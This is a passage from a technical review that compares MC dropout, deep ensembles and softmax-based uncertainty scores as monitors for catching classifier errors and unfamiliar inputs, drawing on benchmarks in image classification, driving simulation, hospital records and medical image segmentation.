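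The study also tested every monitor on corrupted images without changing the thresholds. Accuracy on the corrupted digits fell to 76%, but it was 96% among the images that maximum softmax probability accepted at the 10% setting. However, this monitor accepted only 49% of the images and raised false alarms on about 38% of the correct answers. MC dropout with the average softmax value had the same accuracy on accepted images and accepted the same share of images.

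### Their findings on settings, and their advice

Weiss and Tonella trained ten networks at each dropout rate from 0.1 to 0.9 and measured average precision. On digits, it changed little up to a rate of 0.7, while on CIFAR-10 it began to decline at about 0.4. Rates of 0.2 to 0.3 generally worked well, and very high rates made results worse.

Average precision also rises with the number of errors, so if a higher dropout rate makes the network less accurate, the curve could stay flat even as the ranking gets worse. The result is good evidence against raising the rate just to get more variation between passes, but weaker evidence that every rate up to 0.7 works equally well.

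About 20 passes gave nearly the same supervised accuracy as many more. The variation ratio was again the exception, because 20 passes allow only a few thresholds. Weiss and Tonella also found that settings with low supervised accuracy were more sensitive to small changes in training length or the number of passes.

Weiss and Tonella advise engineers to use a supervisor in every case, and to build it from a deep ensemble if they have the resources. With fewer resources, engineers could use MC dropout, which is quick to train but slow to run, or the softmax output of a single pass, which is quick in both. For MC dropout, Weiss and Tonella suggest about 20 passes with predictive entropy, mutual information or the average softmax value. They warn against adding extra randomness. They also advise engineers to compare several scores on the actual system and to keep checking them after release.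 Their library, uncertainty-wizard, computes several scores at once.

The last recommendation has the strongest support, since no score was best on every task. The results give developers of classifiers little reason to choose MC dropout over a single pass. All four tasks were classification, so the results don't show whether the same is true for networks that predict a quantity.

### Driving scenes in Torch-Uncertainty

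A more recent benchmark gives a less favourable result for MC dropout. *Torch-Uncertainty* (Lafage, Laurent and colleagues, 2025) presents a software library of uncertainty methods and compares several of them on MUAD, a collection of synthetic driving scenes. A UNet, a convolutional network often used to outline objects, assigns each pixel to one of 15 classes. A separate test set contains objects from six classes absent from training.

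MC dropout used ten passes, and each ensemble had four members. The results are averages over three training runs. In the table, AURC and AUGRC are in percent, and lower is better. The last column gives the false-alarm rate for unfamiliar content, which is the share of familiar pixels a monitor flags when its threshold catches 95% of the unfamiliar ones.

| | Pixel accuracy | AURC | AUGRC | False alarms, unfamiliar content |
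|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary UNet | 93.59% | 0.79 | 0.69 | 57.2% |
| MC dropout | 92.62% | 1.01 | 0.88 | 49.3% |
| Masksembles | 92.87% | 0.94 | 0.83 | 48.4% |
| Packed-Ensembles | 93.65% | 0.77 | 0.68 | 53.0% |
| Deep ensemble | 94.29% | 0.63 | 0.56 | 51.4% |

MC dropout was worse than the ordinary network at selective classification, where the monitor rejects doubtful predictions to reduce errors among the rest. Its calibration error was also about three times as high (1.52% versus 0.51%). But it was better at detecting unfamiliar content.

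Part of the first result comes from accuracy. The MC dropout network got 7.38% of pixels wrong and the ordinary one 6.41%, so its monitor had about 15% more errors to catch. AUGRC makes it possible to separate this effect from the ranking, because it depends only on the error rate e and the AUROC for detecting errors:

AUGRC = e²/2 + e(1 − e)(1 − AUROC)

The first term remains even with a perfect ranking, and the second comes from errors ranked as safer than correct answers. The benchmark's figures imply an AUROC of about 0.919 for the ordinary network and 0.911 for MC dropout. If AUROC had stayed at 0.919, MC dropout's additional errors alone would have raised AUGRC from 0.69 to about 0.82. That is roughly 0.13 of the total increase of 0.19, and the slightly worse ranking accounts for the rest.

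MC dropout also did worse at 80% coverage. With a fifth of the pixels rejected, the error rate among accepted pixels was 1.72% for MC dropout and 1.20% for the ordinary network. The monitor caught about 81% of the errors made with MC dropout and about 85% of those made by the ordinary network. Dropout made the predictions worse and did not make the errors easier to find.

### Why MC dropout could still detect unfamiliar content better

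Both results can be true because detecting errors and detecting unfamiliar inputs are different tasks. If dropout makes the network mistake a familiar kerb for road, AURC gets worse. The test for unfamiliar content still counts the kerb as familiar, so its result changes only if the kerb's uncertainty score changes.

Dropout can also help detect unfamiliar objects, whose pixels the selective test leaves out. Suppose the ordinary network gives such an object a 0.99 probability of being a car, and the average over ten stochastic passes is 0.80. The lower probability makes the object easier to flag but does not change the ranking of errors among familiar pixels.

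The false-alarm measure can also change sharply when the scores of the least uncertain unfamiliar pixels change, because its threshold has to be low enough to catch nearly all unfamiliar pixels. Across all thresholds, the AUROC for unfamiliar content rose only from 0.813 to 0.832. Similarly, BatchEnsemble had the lowest false-alarm rate for unfamiliar content, at 48.0%, but also the lowest pixel accuracy and the worst AUGRC, at 1.01. The deep ensemble was better than the ordinary network on both tasks.

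None of these monitors would be practical in a car at the threshold used for the last column, because even the best flags almost half of all familiar pixels and the car could not stop for every flag. The drop from 57.2% to 49.3% shows that dropout carried some additional information about unfamiliar objects.

### Accuracy can take the credit

Lafage and colleagues also compared one vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches, with an ensemble of three on ImageNet. The ensemble improved accuracy from 80.67% to 82.19% and AUGRC from 3.89 to 3.46. The same calculation gives an AUROC of about 0.87 for detecting errors in both cases, so nearly all the improvement in AUGRC came from making fewer mistakes.

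How best to use the passes depends on where the gain comes from. If averaging improves the answers but not the ranking, a developer can use the average probability as both prediction and score, without a separate measure of disagreement. If averaging makes the answers worse, a better score has to make up for that loss before it brings any benefit.

A lower AURC can come from fewer errors or from scores that rank errors better. Lafage and colleagues report accuracy alongside AURC and AUGRC, but not the AUROC for errors in these comparisons, so readers have to work out the ranking themselves. Weiss and Tonella separate the two effects for MC dropout by reusing the same weights, but their overall ranking of ensembles mixes them. *VOLTA* (Ray and Srivastava, 2026) also uses AURC in a CIFAR-10 comparison that includes MC dropout, and a lower AURC there could come from either effect.

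### Simulated membranes in CHASE

*CHASE* (Jhawar, Geng and colleagues, 2026) tests the scores on data other than ordinary photographs. Its networks predicted whether a thin neck still joined two giant vesicles, which are cell-sized bubbles of membrane. The input described 64 video frames using six measurements, including the distance between the vesicles and the brightness of any visible bridge. A simulator supplied the true answers because the neck can be invisible in a flat image.

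Jhawar and colleagues generated ten datasets, each with 672 test sequences, and trained the methods on the same measurements using similar recurrent networks, which process a sequence step by step. They used validation data to choose thresholds that would accept about 90% or 80% of cases. The table gives averages over the ten datasets. The last column is calculated from the other figures, assuming exactly 80% coverage.

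| | Accuracy without rejection | Risk at 90% coverage | Risk at 80% coverage | Share of errors caught at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 90.1% | 6.45% | 4.40% | 65% |
| MC dropout | 89.4% | 6.71% | 4.50% | 66% |
| Deep ensemble | 90.5% | 5.96% | 3.82% | 68% |

MC dropout left slightly more errors among accepted cases than maximum softmax probability, but it also made more errors before any cases were rejected. The two methods caught nearly equal shares of their errors. At 80% coverage, the risk of MC dropout was 0.10 percentage points higher, but this is weak evidence about which method is better because its risk varied between datasets with a standard deviation of 1.17 points.

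Reporting accuracy without rejection alongside risk makes this comparison easier to interpret. The deep ensemble has a larger advantage in risk, 0.58 percentage points, but part of it again comes from higher accuracy without rejection. SelectiveNet, Deep Gamblers and ConfidNet, which learn when to reject, had risks between 4.51% and 6.86% and also did no better than maximum softmax probability.

These results agree with the ImageNet benchmark by Hofman and colleagues, in which an ordinary single network was highly competitive at choosing which predictions to reject. These results extend the evidence to another kind of data, but one simulated task and a small recurrent network can't establish a general rule.

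### Mutual information or predictive entropy?

In theory, mutual information should miss mistakes on ambiguous inputs where all the passes agree, like input A in the earlier example. In Weiss and Tonella's results, it had no consistent advantage over predictive entropy. At the 10% setting on ordinary images, the two scores had the same S₁ to two decimal places on every task. On ImageNet, mutual information flagged about 44% of the errors and predictive entropy about 48%, at similar false-alarm rates.

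The difference was larger on corrupted ImageNet photographs, where mutual information should in theory work best. Mutual information caught about 62% of the errors, compared with about 74% for predictive entropy, and raised slightly more false alarms. Both still had an S₁ score of 0.62, because mutual information accepted more of the errors, which increased its coverage.

Mutual information had a better average rank than predictive entropy on digits and traffic signs, but these ranks include the corrupted images and use the same S₁ score. On corrupted digits at the 10% setting, mutual information had the higher S₁, 0.70 against 0.63. It accepted more images, but the accuracy among them was 92%, compared with 96% for predictive entropy.

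Predictive entropy is therefore a safer default than mutual information for catching wrong answers. The average softmax value is even simpler and did about as well or better on the ordinary test images in all four tasks. Mutual information may be more useful for purposes such as choosing new training examples, where the developer wants to leave out inherently ambiguous inputs.

### Can the two kinds of uncertainty be told apart?

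To show that the average entropy of the passes measures aleatoric uncertainty and the mutual information measures epistemic uncertainty, an experiment would have to change one kind of uncertainty while holding the other fixed. For example, randomizing some training labels should raise the aleatoric part. Training on a tenth of the data should mainly raise the epistemic part, at least if the remaining examples are as noisy as before.

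MC dropout could fail the second test because, at a fixed dropout rate, the spread of its predictions need not shrink as the data increase. The average entropy of the passes also reflects more than noise in the data. Switching off more units can make each pass less certain, which would raise this supposedly aleatoric part of the uncertainty even though the data have not changed.

Few studies directly compare how well different methods separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. Ray and Srivastava describe one from 2022, in which Valdenegro-Toro and Mori compared deep ensembles, MC dropout, DropConnect and Flipout. Ensembles did best overall, which favours them over dropout, but the ranking alone doesn't establish that even the best method separates the two reliably.

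The vesicle experiment offers indirect evidence, because its simulator recorded which sequences had too little visible evidence for a reliable decision. The reported figures imply that about a quarter of all sequences were ambiguous in this sense. Among the sequences each method rejected at 80% coverage, 34.5% were ambiguous with MC dropout, 33.9% with maximum softmax probability and 35.1% with the deep ensemble. A rejection is therefore only a weak sign that the evidence was inadequate. The experiment tests each method's overall rejection score, not the division into two parts, but the additional passes barely changed the share of ambiguous sequences among those rejected.

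Jhawar and colleagues did better with a method designed for ambiguity. Their network contains two predictors of the next video frame, one for joined vesicles and one for separate ones, and they take a small difference between the predictors' errors as a sign of ambiguous evidence. Using this difference alone raised the share of rejected cases that were ambiguous to 39.1%, with a risk of 3.80%. Their full system reached 48.1%, but its rejection rule was trained on the simulator's ambiguity labels, which a developer working with real data would rarely have.

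A developer who wants to use the two parts to choose between asking for a clearer input and collecting more training data should test that choice separately. For example, several people could label a sample of the flagged cases. If they disagree, the input is probably ambiguous, and if they agree on an answer that the network missed, more training data might help. Comparing their labels with the two scores would show whether the scores separate these two kinds of case for that network.

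## Do the scores rise on shifted and unfamiliar inputs?

The scores usually rise on average for shifted and unfamiliar inputs, but often too little to match the increase in errors or to separate unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones. Distribution shift is a harder test than ordinary test data because the masks vary the network only around the one solution found in training. If that solution extrapolates badly, the altered copies can all make similar errors.

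Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) give an example of how this can happen in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. They trained a network to classify airplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. The training task did not require the network to distinguish cats from dogs, so its internal representations of the two overlapped heavily. Mahalanobis distance, which relies on those representations, separated the dogs from the familiar images with an AUROC of only 0.537. Li and colleagues did not test dropout, but switching units off cannot add a feature that the network never learned, so most passes would probably give a dog the same wrong label, cat.

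### Gaps between clusters of training data

Unfamiliar inputs can also lie between familiar ones. For example, if a network is trained on temperatures from January and July, its uncertainty should be higher for a prediction in April than for one in either of those months. Foong, Burt and colleagues (2019), in *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, prove that MC dropout cannot produce this pattern in a fully connected ReLU network with one hidden layer if the masks apply only to the hidden units.

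The proof follows from the earlier formula for a linear unit. With the usual rescaling, the variance of the passes at input x is

variance(x) = [p/(1 − p)] Σ_i w_i² a_i(x)²

where a_i(x) is the output of hidden unit i and w_i is the weight from that unit to the network's output. Along any straight line through the inputs, a ReLU unit's output is zero on one side of some point and rises steadily on the other. Its square is therefore flat and then curves upwards. A sum of such curves can form a valley but never a hump, so the variance between two points is never higher than at the more uncertain of the two. If the standard deviation is 0.1 in January and 0.2 in July, it can't exceed 0.2 in April. No choice of dropout rate, training data or weight decay changes this.

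An exact Bayesian treatment of the same kind of network doesn't have this limit. Foong and colleagues trained networks with 50 hidden units on two clusters of points and compared them with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow sampling method, and with the Gaussian process that the network approaches as its width grows. Both are close approximations to the exact answer, and both were much more uncertain between the clusters than at them. MC dropout was as confident in the gap as near the data.

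The limit does not apply to deeper networks. Foong and colleagues also prove that, for any dropout rate, a network with two hidden layers can match any continuous mean and variance as closely as desired, again with no dropout on the inputs. But training did not produce such networks. Between the clusters, the standard deviation from MC dropout was often about a tenth of the Gaussian process's, and extra layers did not help. In another experiment, they started from weights that already gave high uncertainty in the gap, and further training removed that uncertainty. They conclude that the training objective is at least partly responsible for the low uncertainty.

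Gal and Ghahramani's over-confident solar irradiance network, which had five hidden layers, is consistent with this.

The evidence is less clear for mean-field inference, a related method that gives every weight its own independent normal distribution. *'In-Between' Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019) reports that it did well on standard regression datasets but could fail badly on test points from a gap in the training data. *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* (2022) found that it gave substantial uncertainty in the gap in a network with three layers of 100 units, though less than Hamiltonian Monte Carlo did. The first result suggests that good scores on standard regression tests are weak evidence of how a method behaves in gaps, though neither result is about dropout.

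Foong and colleagues then used the spread to choose training examples from 11,934 measurements of a ship's propulsion system. They started each network with five random examples, then added 50 more one at a time, each time choosing the one with the highest variance. The table gives the final root-mean-square error.

| | Chosen by uncertainty | Chosen at random |
|---|---|---|
| MC dropout, 1 hidden layer | 0.69 | 0.22 |
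| MC dropout, 2 hidden layers | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| MC dropout, 3 hidden layers | 0.38 | 0.43 |
| MC dropout, 4 hidden layers | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| Gaussian process, 1-layer limit | 0.04 | 0.12 |

With one hidden layer, choosing examples by their dropout spread worked far worse than choosing them at random. The spread stayed high in clusters the method had already sampled heavily, so the method kept returning to them. This, rather than the gap, was the immediate cause of the poor result. It is a practical example of Osband and colleagues' complaint that more data need not narrow the dropout spread.

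These results concern regression with few input variables and little data. The theorem applies less directly to photographs, because a new image rarely lies between two others in any simple sense.

### Corrupted images, text and advertisements in 2019

The standard early comparison for classifiers is *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* by Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), who trained networks on ordinary data and tested them on gradually worse versions of it. They corrupted CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images in 16 ways, such as blur and noise, each at five strengths. They also rotated and shifted handwritten digits, mixed unknown topics into newsgroup posts, and replaced random features in 37 million records of online advertisements.

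The comparison covered an ordinary network, temperature scaling, MC dropout, dropout before the last layer only, ensembles of ten networks and several methods with random weights. On images, the dropout methods used at least 128 passes. The table summarises the results over the corrupted versions of each image collection. A quarter of the corrupted versions had a calibration error above the figure in the "upper quarter" columns. Lower is better throughout.

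| | CIFAR-10 Brier score, median | CIFAR-10 calibration error, median | CIFAR-10 calibration error, upper quarter | ImageNet Brier score, median | ImageNet calibration error, median | ImageNet calibration error, upper quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.425 | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.733 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.392 | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.726 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Last-layer dropout | 0.416 | 0.136 | 0.292 | 0.723 | 0.071 | 0.123 |
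| MC dropout | 0.349 | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.754 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.299 | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.667 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

Accuracy and calibration got worse for every method as the corruption increased. On CIFAR-10, MC dropout was typically as well calibrated as the ensemble, but less well calibrated on the most damaging corruptions. MC dropout and temperature scaling were still much better calibrated than the ordinary network, with upper-quartile calibration errors of 0.174 and 0.180 respectively.

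On ImageNet, MC dropout again had a lower calibration error than the ordinary network, meaning its confidence matched its accuracy better, but its Brier score, which measures the overall quality of its probabilities, was slightly worse. Ovadia and colleagues tuned every method's settings on the other tasks but not on ImageNet, which may have contributed to this result.

Using dropout only in the last layer saved computation but lost much of the benefit. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, last-layer dropout was about as badly calibrated as the ordinary network, and on the newsgroup posts it showed less uncertainty about unknown topics than full dropout did. A developer who uses it may therefore get no warning when the data have changed.

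Deep ensembles did best on most tasks. On the advertising data, however, MC dropout had a better Brier score than the ensemble once more than 60% of the categorical features were random. Networks with twice as many filters were no better calibrated under strong shift, so the ensembles' advantage didn't come simply from their size.

A method can outperform the others and still perform poorly. In a test on DNA sequences, networks were trained on ten classes of bacteria and tested on sequences from those classes and 60 others. Even with the best method, less than 65% of the predictions with a confidence of at least 0.9 were correct. The digit networks gave mostly confident answers for images from a different dataset.

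### The comparison of January 2026

Zamyatin and colleagues repeated part of this work and added BatchEnsemble. They trained ResNet-18, a convolutional network with 18 layers, on CIFAR-10, and tested it on CIFAR-10 images at the strongest of the five corruption levels and on SVHN's photographs of house numbers. Every method except the ordinary network had four members or passes, and the results are averages over five training runs. The last column is the share of SVHN images that a monitor accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images.

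| | Accuracy, corrupted | Calibration error, corrupted | Mutual information, corrupted | AUROC, house numbers | House numbers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.558 | 0.323 | – | 0.893 | 31.8% |
| MC dropout | 0.578 | 0.251 | 0.088 | 0.884 | 32.4% |
| BatchEnsemble | 0.547 | 0.308 | 0.008 | 0.888 | 29.7% |
| Deep ensemble | 0.575 | 0.206 | 0.176 | 0.924 | 19.9% |

On corrupted images, MC dropout and the deep ensemble were about equally accurate, so accuracy can't explain the difference in their calibration. The ensemble's members disagreed twice as much, which lowered the confidence of their average. If nearly all the calibration error was overconfidence, the average confidence was about 0.88 for the ordinary network, 0.83 for MC dropout and 0.78 for the ensemble. All three were right less than 60% of the time. The ensemble was the best calibrated, but a threshold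 chosen by trusting its probabilities would still accept far too many errors.

MC dropout's scores rose as the inputs became less familiar. Its mutual information was 0.022 on familiar images, 0.088 on corrupted ones, and 0.122 on house numbers. But it detected the house numbers no better than the ordinary network did. Dropout raised their average predictive entropy from 0.480 to 0.608, but it also raised that of the familiar images from 0.073 to 0.120.

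The difference in AUROC between MC dropout and the ordinary network is too small to show that dropout is worse, since the 95% confidence interval for the ordinary network runs from 0.869 to 0.917. The ensemble's lead over MC dropout is clearer. BatchEnsemble's results resembled those of the ordinary network. A variant that rescales weights inside each filter had a higher AUROC on house numbers (0.911) but lower accuracy on corrupted images (0.521).

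The house-number test is limited evidence about dropout. Zamyatin and colleagues scored every method by the largest average softmax value, so they did not test whether disagreement between passes would have separated the two groups better. They used only four passes at a dropout rate of 0.1. They also describe training the network without dropout and adding dropout only for testing, which would make this injected dropout. In the driving benchmark by Lafage and colleagues, MC dropout did detect unfamiliar objects somewhat better than an ordinary network.

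### Patients unlike those in the training data

*Trust Issues* (Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà, 2020) tested the scores on hospital records, where the unfamiliar inputs were real groups of patients rather than artificially corrupted photographs. The networks used 588 features, computed from measurements such as heart rate and blood pressure over the first 48 hours of intensive care, to predict whether a patient would die in hospital. The records came from two American collections: MIMIC-III, with 21,139 stays at one Boston hospital, and eICU, with 38,072 stays at many hospitals. On familiar patients, MC dropout, the ordinary network and the standard ensemble all predicted deaths with an AUROC of about 0.85.

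Ulmer and colleagues multiplied one randomly chosen feature by 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000, as a faulty device or a typing error might. With most methods, including MC dropout, larger distortions were harder to detect, when they should have been easier. The AUROC fell well below 0.5, which means that the uncertainty scores tended to be lower for the corrupted records than for the genuine ones.

Suppose, for example, that a patient's passes give logits between 1.6 and 2.4, which correspond to probabilities of death between 0.83 and 0.92. If a distorted feature makes every logit ten times as large, the logits range from 16 to 24. Their spread has also grown tenfold, but every probability is now above 0.9999, so the probabilities barely differ. A network that predicts a quantity doesn't convert its output to a probability between 0 and 1, which is why the ReLU network's uncertainty band could keep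 widening in the carbon dioxide experiment.

Ulmer and colleagues explain their results in similar terms. A classifier divides the space of possible inputs into regions, many of which extend without limit, and is confident everywhere except near the borders. Combining several slightly different classifiers widens the uncertain strip along each border, but the combination is still confident far from the borders. Adversarial images often lie close to a border, so mutation easily changes their labels, whereas an unfamiliar patient may lie deep inside a region, where the classifiers remain confident.

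In the next test, they removed one group of patients from the training data and checked whether the scores could pick out that group afterwards. The groups included women, men, Black patients, white patients, elective admissions, emergency admissions and people with particular diagnoses. The monitors detected only newborns. The mortality predictions for newborns were useless, with an AUROC between 0.34 and 0.52, so a warning would have been right.

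The most worrying failure was on emergency admissions in MIMIC-III. The scores were barely better than chance at recognising these patients, and the AUROC for predicting their deaths was only 0.71 to 0.74. A hospital using such a system would have received worse predictions without a warning. Part of the drop in performance may have come from a lack of data, because removing emergency patients took away 87% of the training set. The scores should still have risen, since epistemic uncertainty is supposed to reflect a shortage of data.

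Some methods did better on the distorted features. An anchored ensemble, which pulls each member towards a different random starting point to keep the members diverse, detected them. So did a network with random weights, but it predicted deaths poorly even for familiar patients (0.63), and its high uncertainty probably came from underfitting. Two simple models of the inputs alone also detected the distortions, but they too missed most of the patient groups.

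Later work mostly supports these findings but is not fully independent of them. Ulmer and Cinà went on to argue in *Know Your Limits* (2020) that uncertainty estimates from ReLU classifiers cannot reliably detect unfamiliar inputs. Partly because of those results, *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Medical Applications* (2021) advises hospitals to model the inputs directly instead of relying on a classifier's uncertainty. Li and colleagues provide separate evidence from 14 networks trained on ImageNet. With scores based on the softmax output or the logits, a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images also accepted over 60% of unfamiliar ones on average. These scores came from a single pass, so the study confirms the general problem but not the result for MC dropout.

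### Unfamiliar but right, familiar but wrong

In their last test, Ulmer and colleagues found that networks could predict well on an unfamiliar population. They trained on one of two hospital datasets, MIMIC-III and eICU, and treated all patients in the other as unfamiliar. In a plot of both datasets, the patients formed almost completely separate groups. Yet the networks predicted deaths in the new dataset with an AUROC of 0.87, slightly higher than on patients from the dataset they were trained on. MC dropout detected the change slightly when the networks were trained on MIMIC-III and tested on eICU, but not in the opposite direction. A monitor that flagged every patient from the new dataset would have scored perfectly at detecting unfamiliar inputs, but it would have withheld thousands of useful predictions.

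In the opposite case, a patient from the original hospital dies despite having measurements like those of hundreds who recovered. A perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would accept this patient as familiar, so it would not catch the network's mistakenly low estimate of risk.

The house numbers in the 2026 comparison belong to none of the CIFAR-10 classes, so accepting one is always an error. A corrupted photograph of a ship still shows a ship, and the MC dropout network classified 58% of the corrupted images correctly, so a monitor should flag only the other 42%. The AUROC for house numbers does not measure how well it would do this.

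Li and colleagues argue that classifier uncertainty measures doubt about which known label applies, not whether any of them does. Many ImageNet photographs contain objects from several classes, so the networks were uncertain about them, and the uncertainty scores separated these familiar images from unfamiliar ones with an AUROC of only about 0.6. The networks also gave pictures of striped textures, which match no ImageNet class, the same confidence as ordinary photographs.

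They argue that epistemic uncertainty doesn't solve this, because it should shrink as familiar data accumulate, while the number of unfamiliar things in the world stays the same. They trained a Bayesian last layer to recognise airplanes, dogs and trucks. As its training set grew, it got worse at detecting unfamiliar images, and its performance approached that of an ordinary network. MC dropout's spread may not shrink this way, but it too concerns only the known labels.

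Li and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network to be uncertain on a second collection of images. This improved its detection of most kinds of unknown object, but lowered its accuracy by more than 10% on shifted versions of the familiar objects, which it should still have recognised.

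## Have these monitors worked in driving, medicine and engineering?

Five studies tested the uncertainty scores on practical tasks, such as warning that a car is about to leave the road or picking out scans for a doctor to check. The scores often detected failures, but MC dropout raised many false alarms in driving, and in a crash study its spread did not rise on the worst predictions. All five studies used simulations or stored data, so they provide no alarm statistics from live use.

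### Warning before a car leaves the road

Grewal, Tonella and Stocco (2024), in *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification*, tested MC dropout and deep ensembles in the Udacity driving simulator. Their network, DAVE-2, predicts a steering angle from the front camera's image, so it has no softmax output to use as a low-compute uncertainty score. They trained it on more than 32,000 images of driving in sunny weather.

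The test runs contained 265 failures, in which the car left the track. Some happened in extreme conditions, such as snow at night, and others in milder rain, fog or snow. In a third group, deliberately faulty networks drove in sunshine. The alarm worked as follows:

1. Compute the variance of the steering angles for every image of a normal, sunny run.
2. Divide the run into short windows and keep the highest score in each.
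3. Fit a Gamma distribution, a curve for positive numbers, to these scores.
4. Set the threshold at the level that only a chosen share of normal windows, such as 1%, should exceed.
5. In later runs, raise an alarm whenever a window's highest score exceeds the threshold.

Grewal and colleagues checked for alarms one, two and three seconds before each failure. The simulated car drives at 30 miles per hour, so it travels 40 metres in three seconds, which earlier work had found enough to avoid a failure. The table averages the results over the three groups. Precision is the share of alarms that were correct. SelfOracle is an earlier monitor that flags unusual camera images.

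| | Failures caught at 1 s | At 2 s | At 3 s | Precision at 1 s | At 2 s | At 3 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MC dropout, 32 passes | 98% | 95% | 83% | 39% | 38% | 34% |
| Deep ensemble of 5 | 100% | 97% | 84% | 81% | 81% | 71% |
| Deep ensemble of 50 | 100% | 99% | 84% | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| SelfOracle | 94% | 79% | 64% | 67% | 60% | 53% |

MC dropout caught nearly as many failures as the ensembles but raised far more false alarms. Two seconds ahead, it gave about 1.6 false alarms for each correct one, compared with about 0.25 for the ensemble of five. In extreme weather, the precision of MC dropout averaged 22%, and ensembles of five and ten had a precision of only 42%. The ensemble of 50 detected most failures in those conditions without any false alarms. Grewal and colleagues write in their abstract that ensembles achieved this even with relatively few models, but the ensembles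 of five and ten did not do so in extreme weather.

Precision also depends on how often failures occur, and these runs contained many. A driver would care more about false alarms per hour. The MC dropout threshold was set so that 1% of normal windows would exceed it, which means 36 false alarms per hour of ordinary driving if windows last one second. The ensembles used 0.1%, or about four per hour. These are the rates the thresholds were meant to produce, not measured ones. The paper is also unclear about where the false alarms in its precision figures came from, since it refers to normal runs in one place and abnormal conditions in another.

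Grewal and colleagues ranked the methods by F₃ score, which combines precision with recall (the share of failures caught) and gives recall much more weight. MC dropout averaged 76%, about the same as SelfOracle's 75%, while the ensembles of five and 50 averaged 90% and 94%. The F₃ score penalises false alarms only lightly. MC dropout scored 71% in extreme weather, and a monitor that sounded an alarm in every window would score the same if a fifth of the windows preceded a failure.

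More passes did not help MC dropout. Grewal and colleagues tried dropout rates from 0.05 to 0.35 and between 2 and 128 passes. Networks with rates above 0.40 could not complete a lap. The three best settings all used a rate of 0.05, with 32, 64 and 128 passes, and their average precision was 37%, 36% and 36%. The paper gives detailed results only for these three, so the effect of the rate on false alarms is unclear. A stricter threshold lowered the F₃ score of MC dropout, whereas the ensembles did well at every threshold tested. The table shows each method at its best threshold on the test failures, so all its figures are somewhat optimistic.

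The recordings came from an earlier study, but Grewal and colleagues had to train new networks to compute the uncertainty. The network that left the road was therefore apparently not the one whose uncertainty they measured. In the tests of faulty networks, this would mean that a sound network's uncertainty rose on views that a faulty one had steered the car into. That could still make a useful alarm, but it is weaker evidence that a network's uncertainty can reveal its own faults. The alarms also never took control of the car, so the study doesn't show how many failures they would have prevented.

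### Estimating performance without labels

*Defensive Perception* (Vogt, Buehler and Schutera, 2023) proposes a monitor for networks that label every pixel of a street scene. The monitor is meant to estimate how well a network is performing after deployment, when nobody supplies the correct labels. It injects dropout after every convolutional layer of the trained network and runs several passes. Different thresholds can then trigger different responses, such as notifying the system, slowing the car and moving it to a safe state.

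For each pixel, they count how many of the n passes choose each class and compute

score = 1 − exp(h_max/n) / Σ_c exp(h_c/n)

where h_c is the number of passes that choose class c, h_max is the largest of these counts, and the sum covers only classes chosen at least once. The score for the whole image is the average over its pixels.

The score is 0 if all five passes agree, 0.35 if they split four to one, and 0.45 if they split three to two. Small disagreements have a large effect on the score, although Vogt and colleagues wanted them to have little. Even if only one pass in 100 disagrees, the score rises from 0 to 0.27.

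The score depends on the number of passes, although it was meant not to. If each pass has a 1% chance of choosing a different class for a pixel, at least one pass will do so in about 5% of pixels when five passes are run and in about 63% when 100 are run. A threshold set for five passes would therefore be far too low for 100.

The first test of the method used handwritten digits, rotated in five-degree steps up to 90 degrees, with 20 passes at a dropout rate of 0.4. The network's accuracy fell by over 90%, while its ordinary confidence fell by only 14%. The new score had a rank correlation of 0.93 with the error, nine points higher than that of ordinary confidence. The new score's advantage is smaller than it looks from the 14% fall, because even a small fall in confidence can trigger an alarm if the threshold is well placed.

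For driving, Vogt and colleagues used stored street images and tried to detect changes to night, rain and snow. They also suggest a version for video that needs less computation because it runs one pass on each of several consecutive frames instead of several passes on one frame. Movement between frames also makes the predictions differ, so the number of frames must be small enough for the car's speed and the camera's frame rate.

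A monitor that correlates well with errors won't necessarily leave fewer of them. *From Failure Prediction to Component Selection in Semantic Segmentation* (Kang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from street scenes, though without dropout. One score had a slightly higher AUROC than another at detecting regions the network got wrong (0.842 against 0.838). But when each score kept 90% of the regions in every image, the first left slightly more failures among them (24.7% against 24.5%). The AUROC pools regions from all images, while the failure rate gives every image equal weight.

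### One score for a whole scan

A network that outlines a tumour gives an uncertainty for every pixel, but a doctor has to decide whether to accept the whole outline. *Comparative Benchmarking of Failure Detection Methods in Medical Image Segmentation* (Zenk, Zimmerer and colleagues, 2024) compared ways to produce one score per image. It used public collections of brain, heart, prostate, lung and kidney scans. Most collections included test images that differed from the training images in hospital, scanner or mix of tumours.

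An outline can be partly right, so the study measured its quality with the Dice score, which is twice the area shared by two outlines divided by the sum of their areas. The score is 1 for identical outlines and 0 for outlines that don't overlap. The risk of accepting a scan is 1 minus the Dice score between the network's outline and the expert's. The study averaged this risk over all thresholds to get the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC). It didn't choose an alarm threshold, so it gives no false-alarm rate.

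The simplest way to score an image is to average the uncertainty of its pixels, and this was usually among the worst. Outlines are often slightly uncertain along their edges, and a large organ has a long edge, so a good outline of a large organ can have a higher average than a bad outline of a small tumour. Zenk and colleagues also tried these alternatives:

- leaving out pixels near the edge of the outline
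- using only the most uncertain small patch of the image
- training a second model to predict the Dice score from features of the uncertainty map
- measuring how far the outlines from different passes or networks overlap.

The first two gave small improvements at best. The trained models helped on most collections but failed badly on the prostate scans, possibly because there were only 26 scans to train on. Five simple features, such as the size of the outline and the number of separate pieces, worked as well as or better than a much larger standard feature set.

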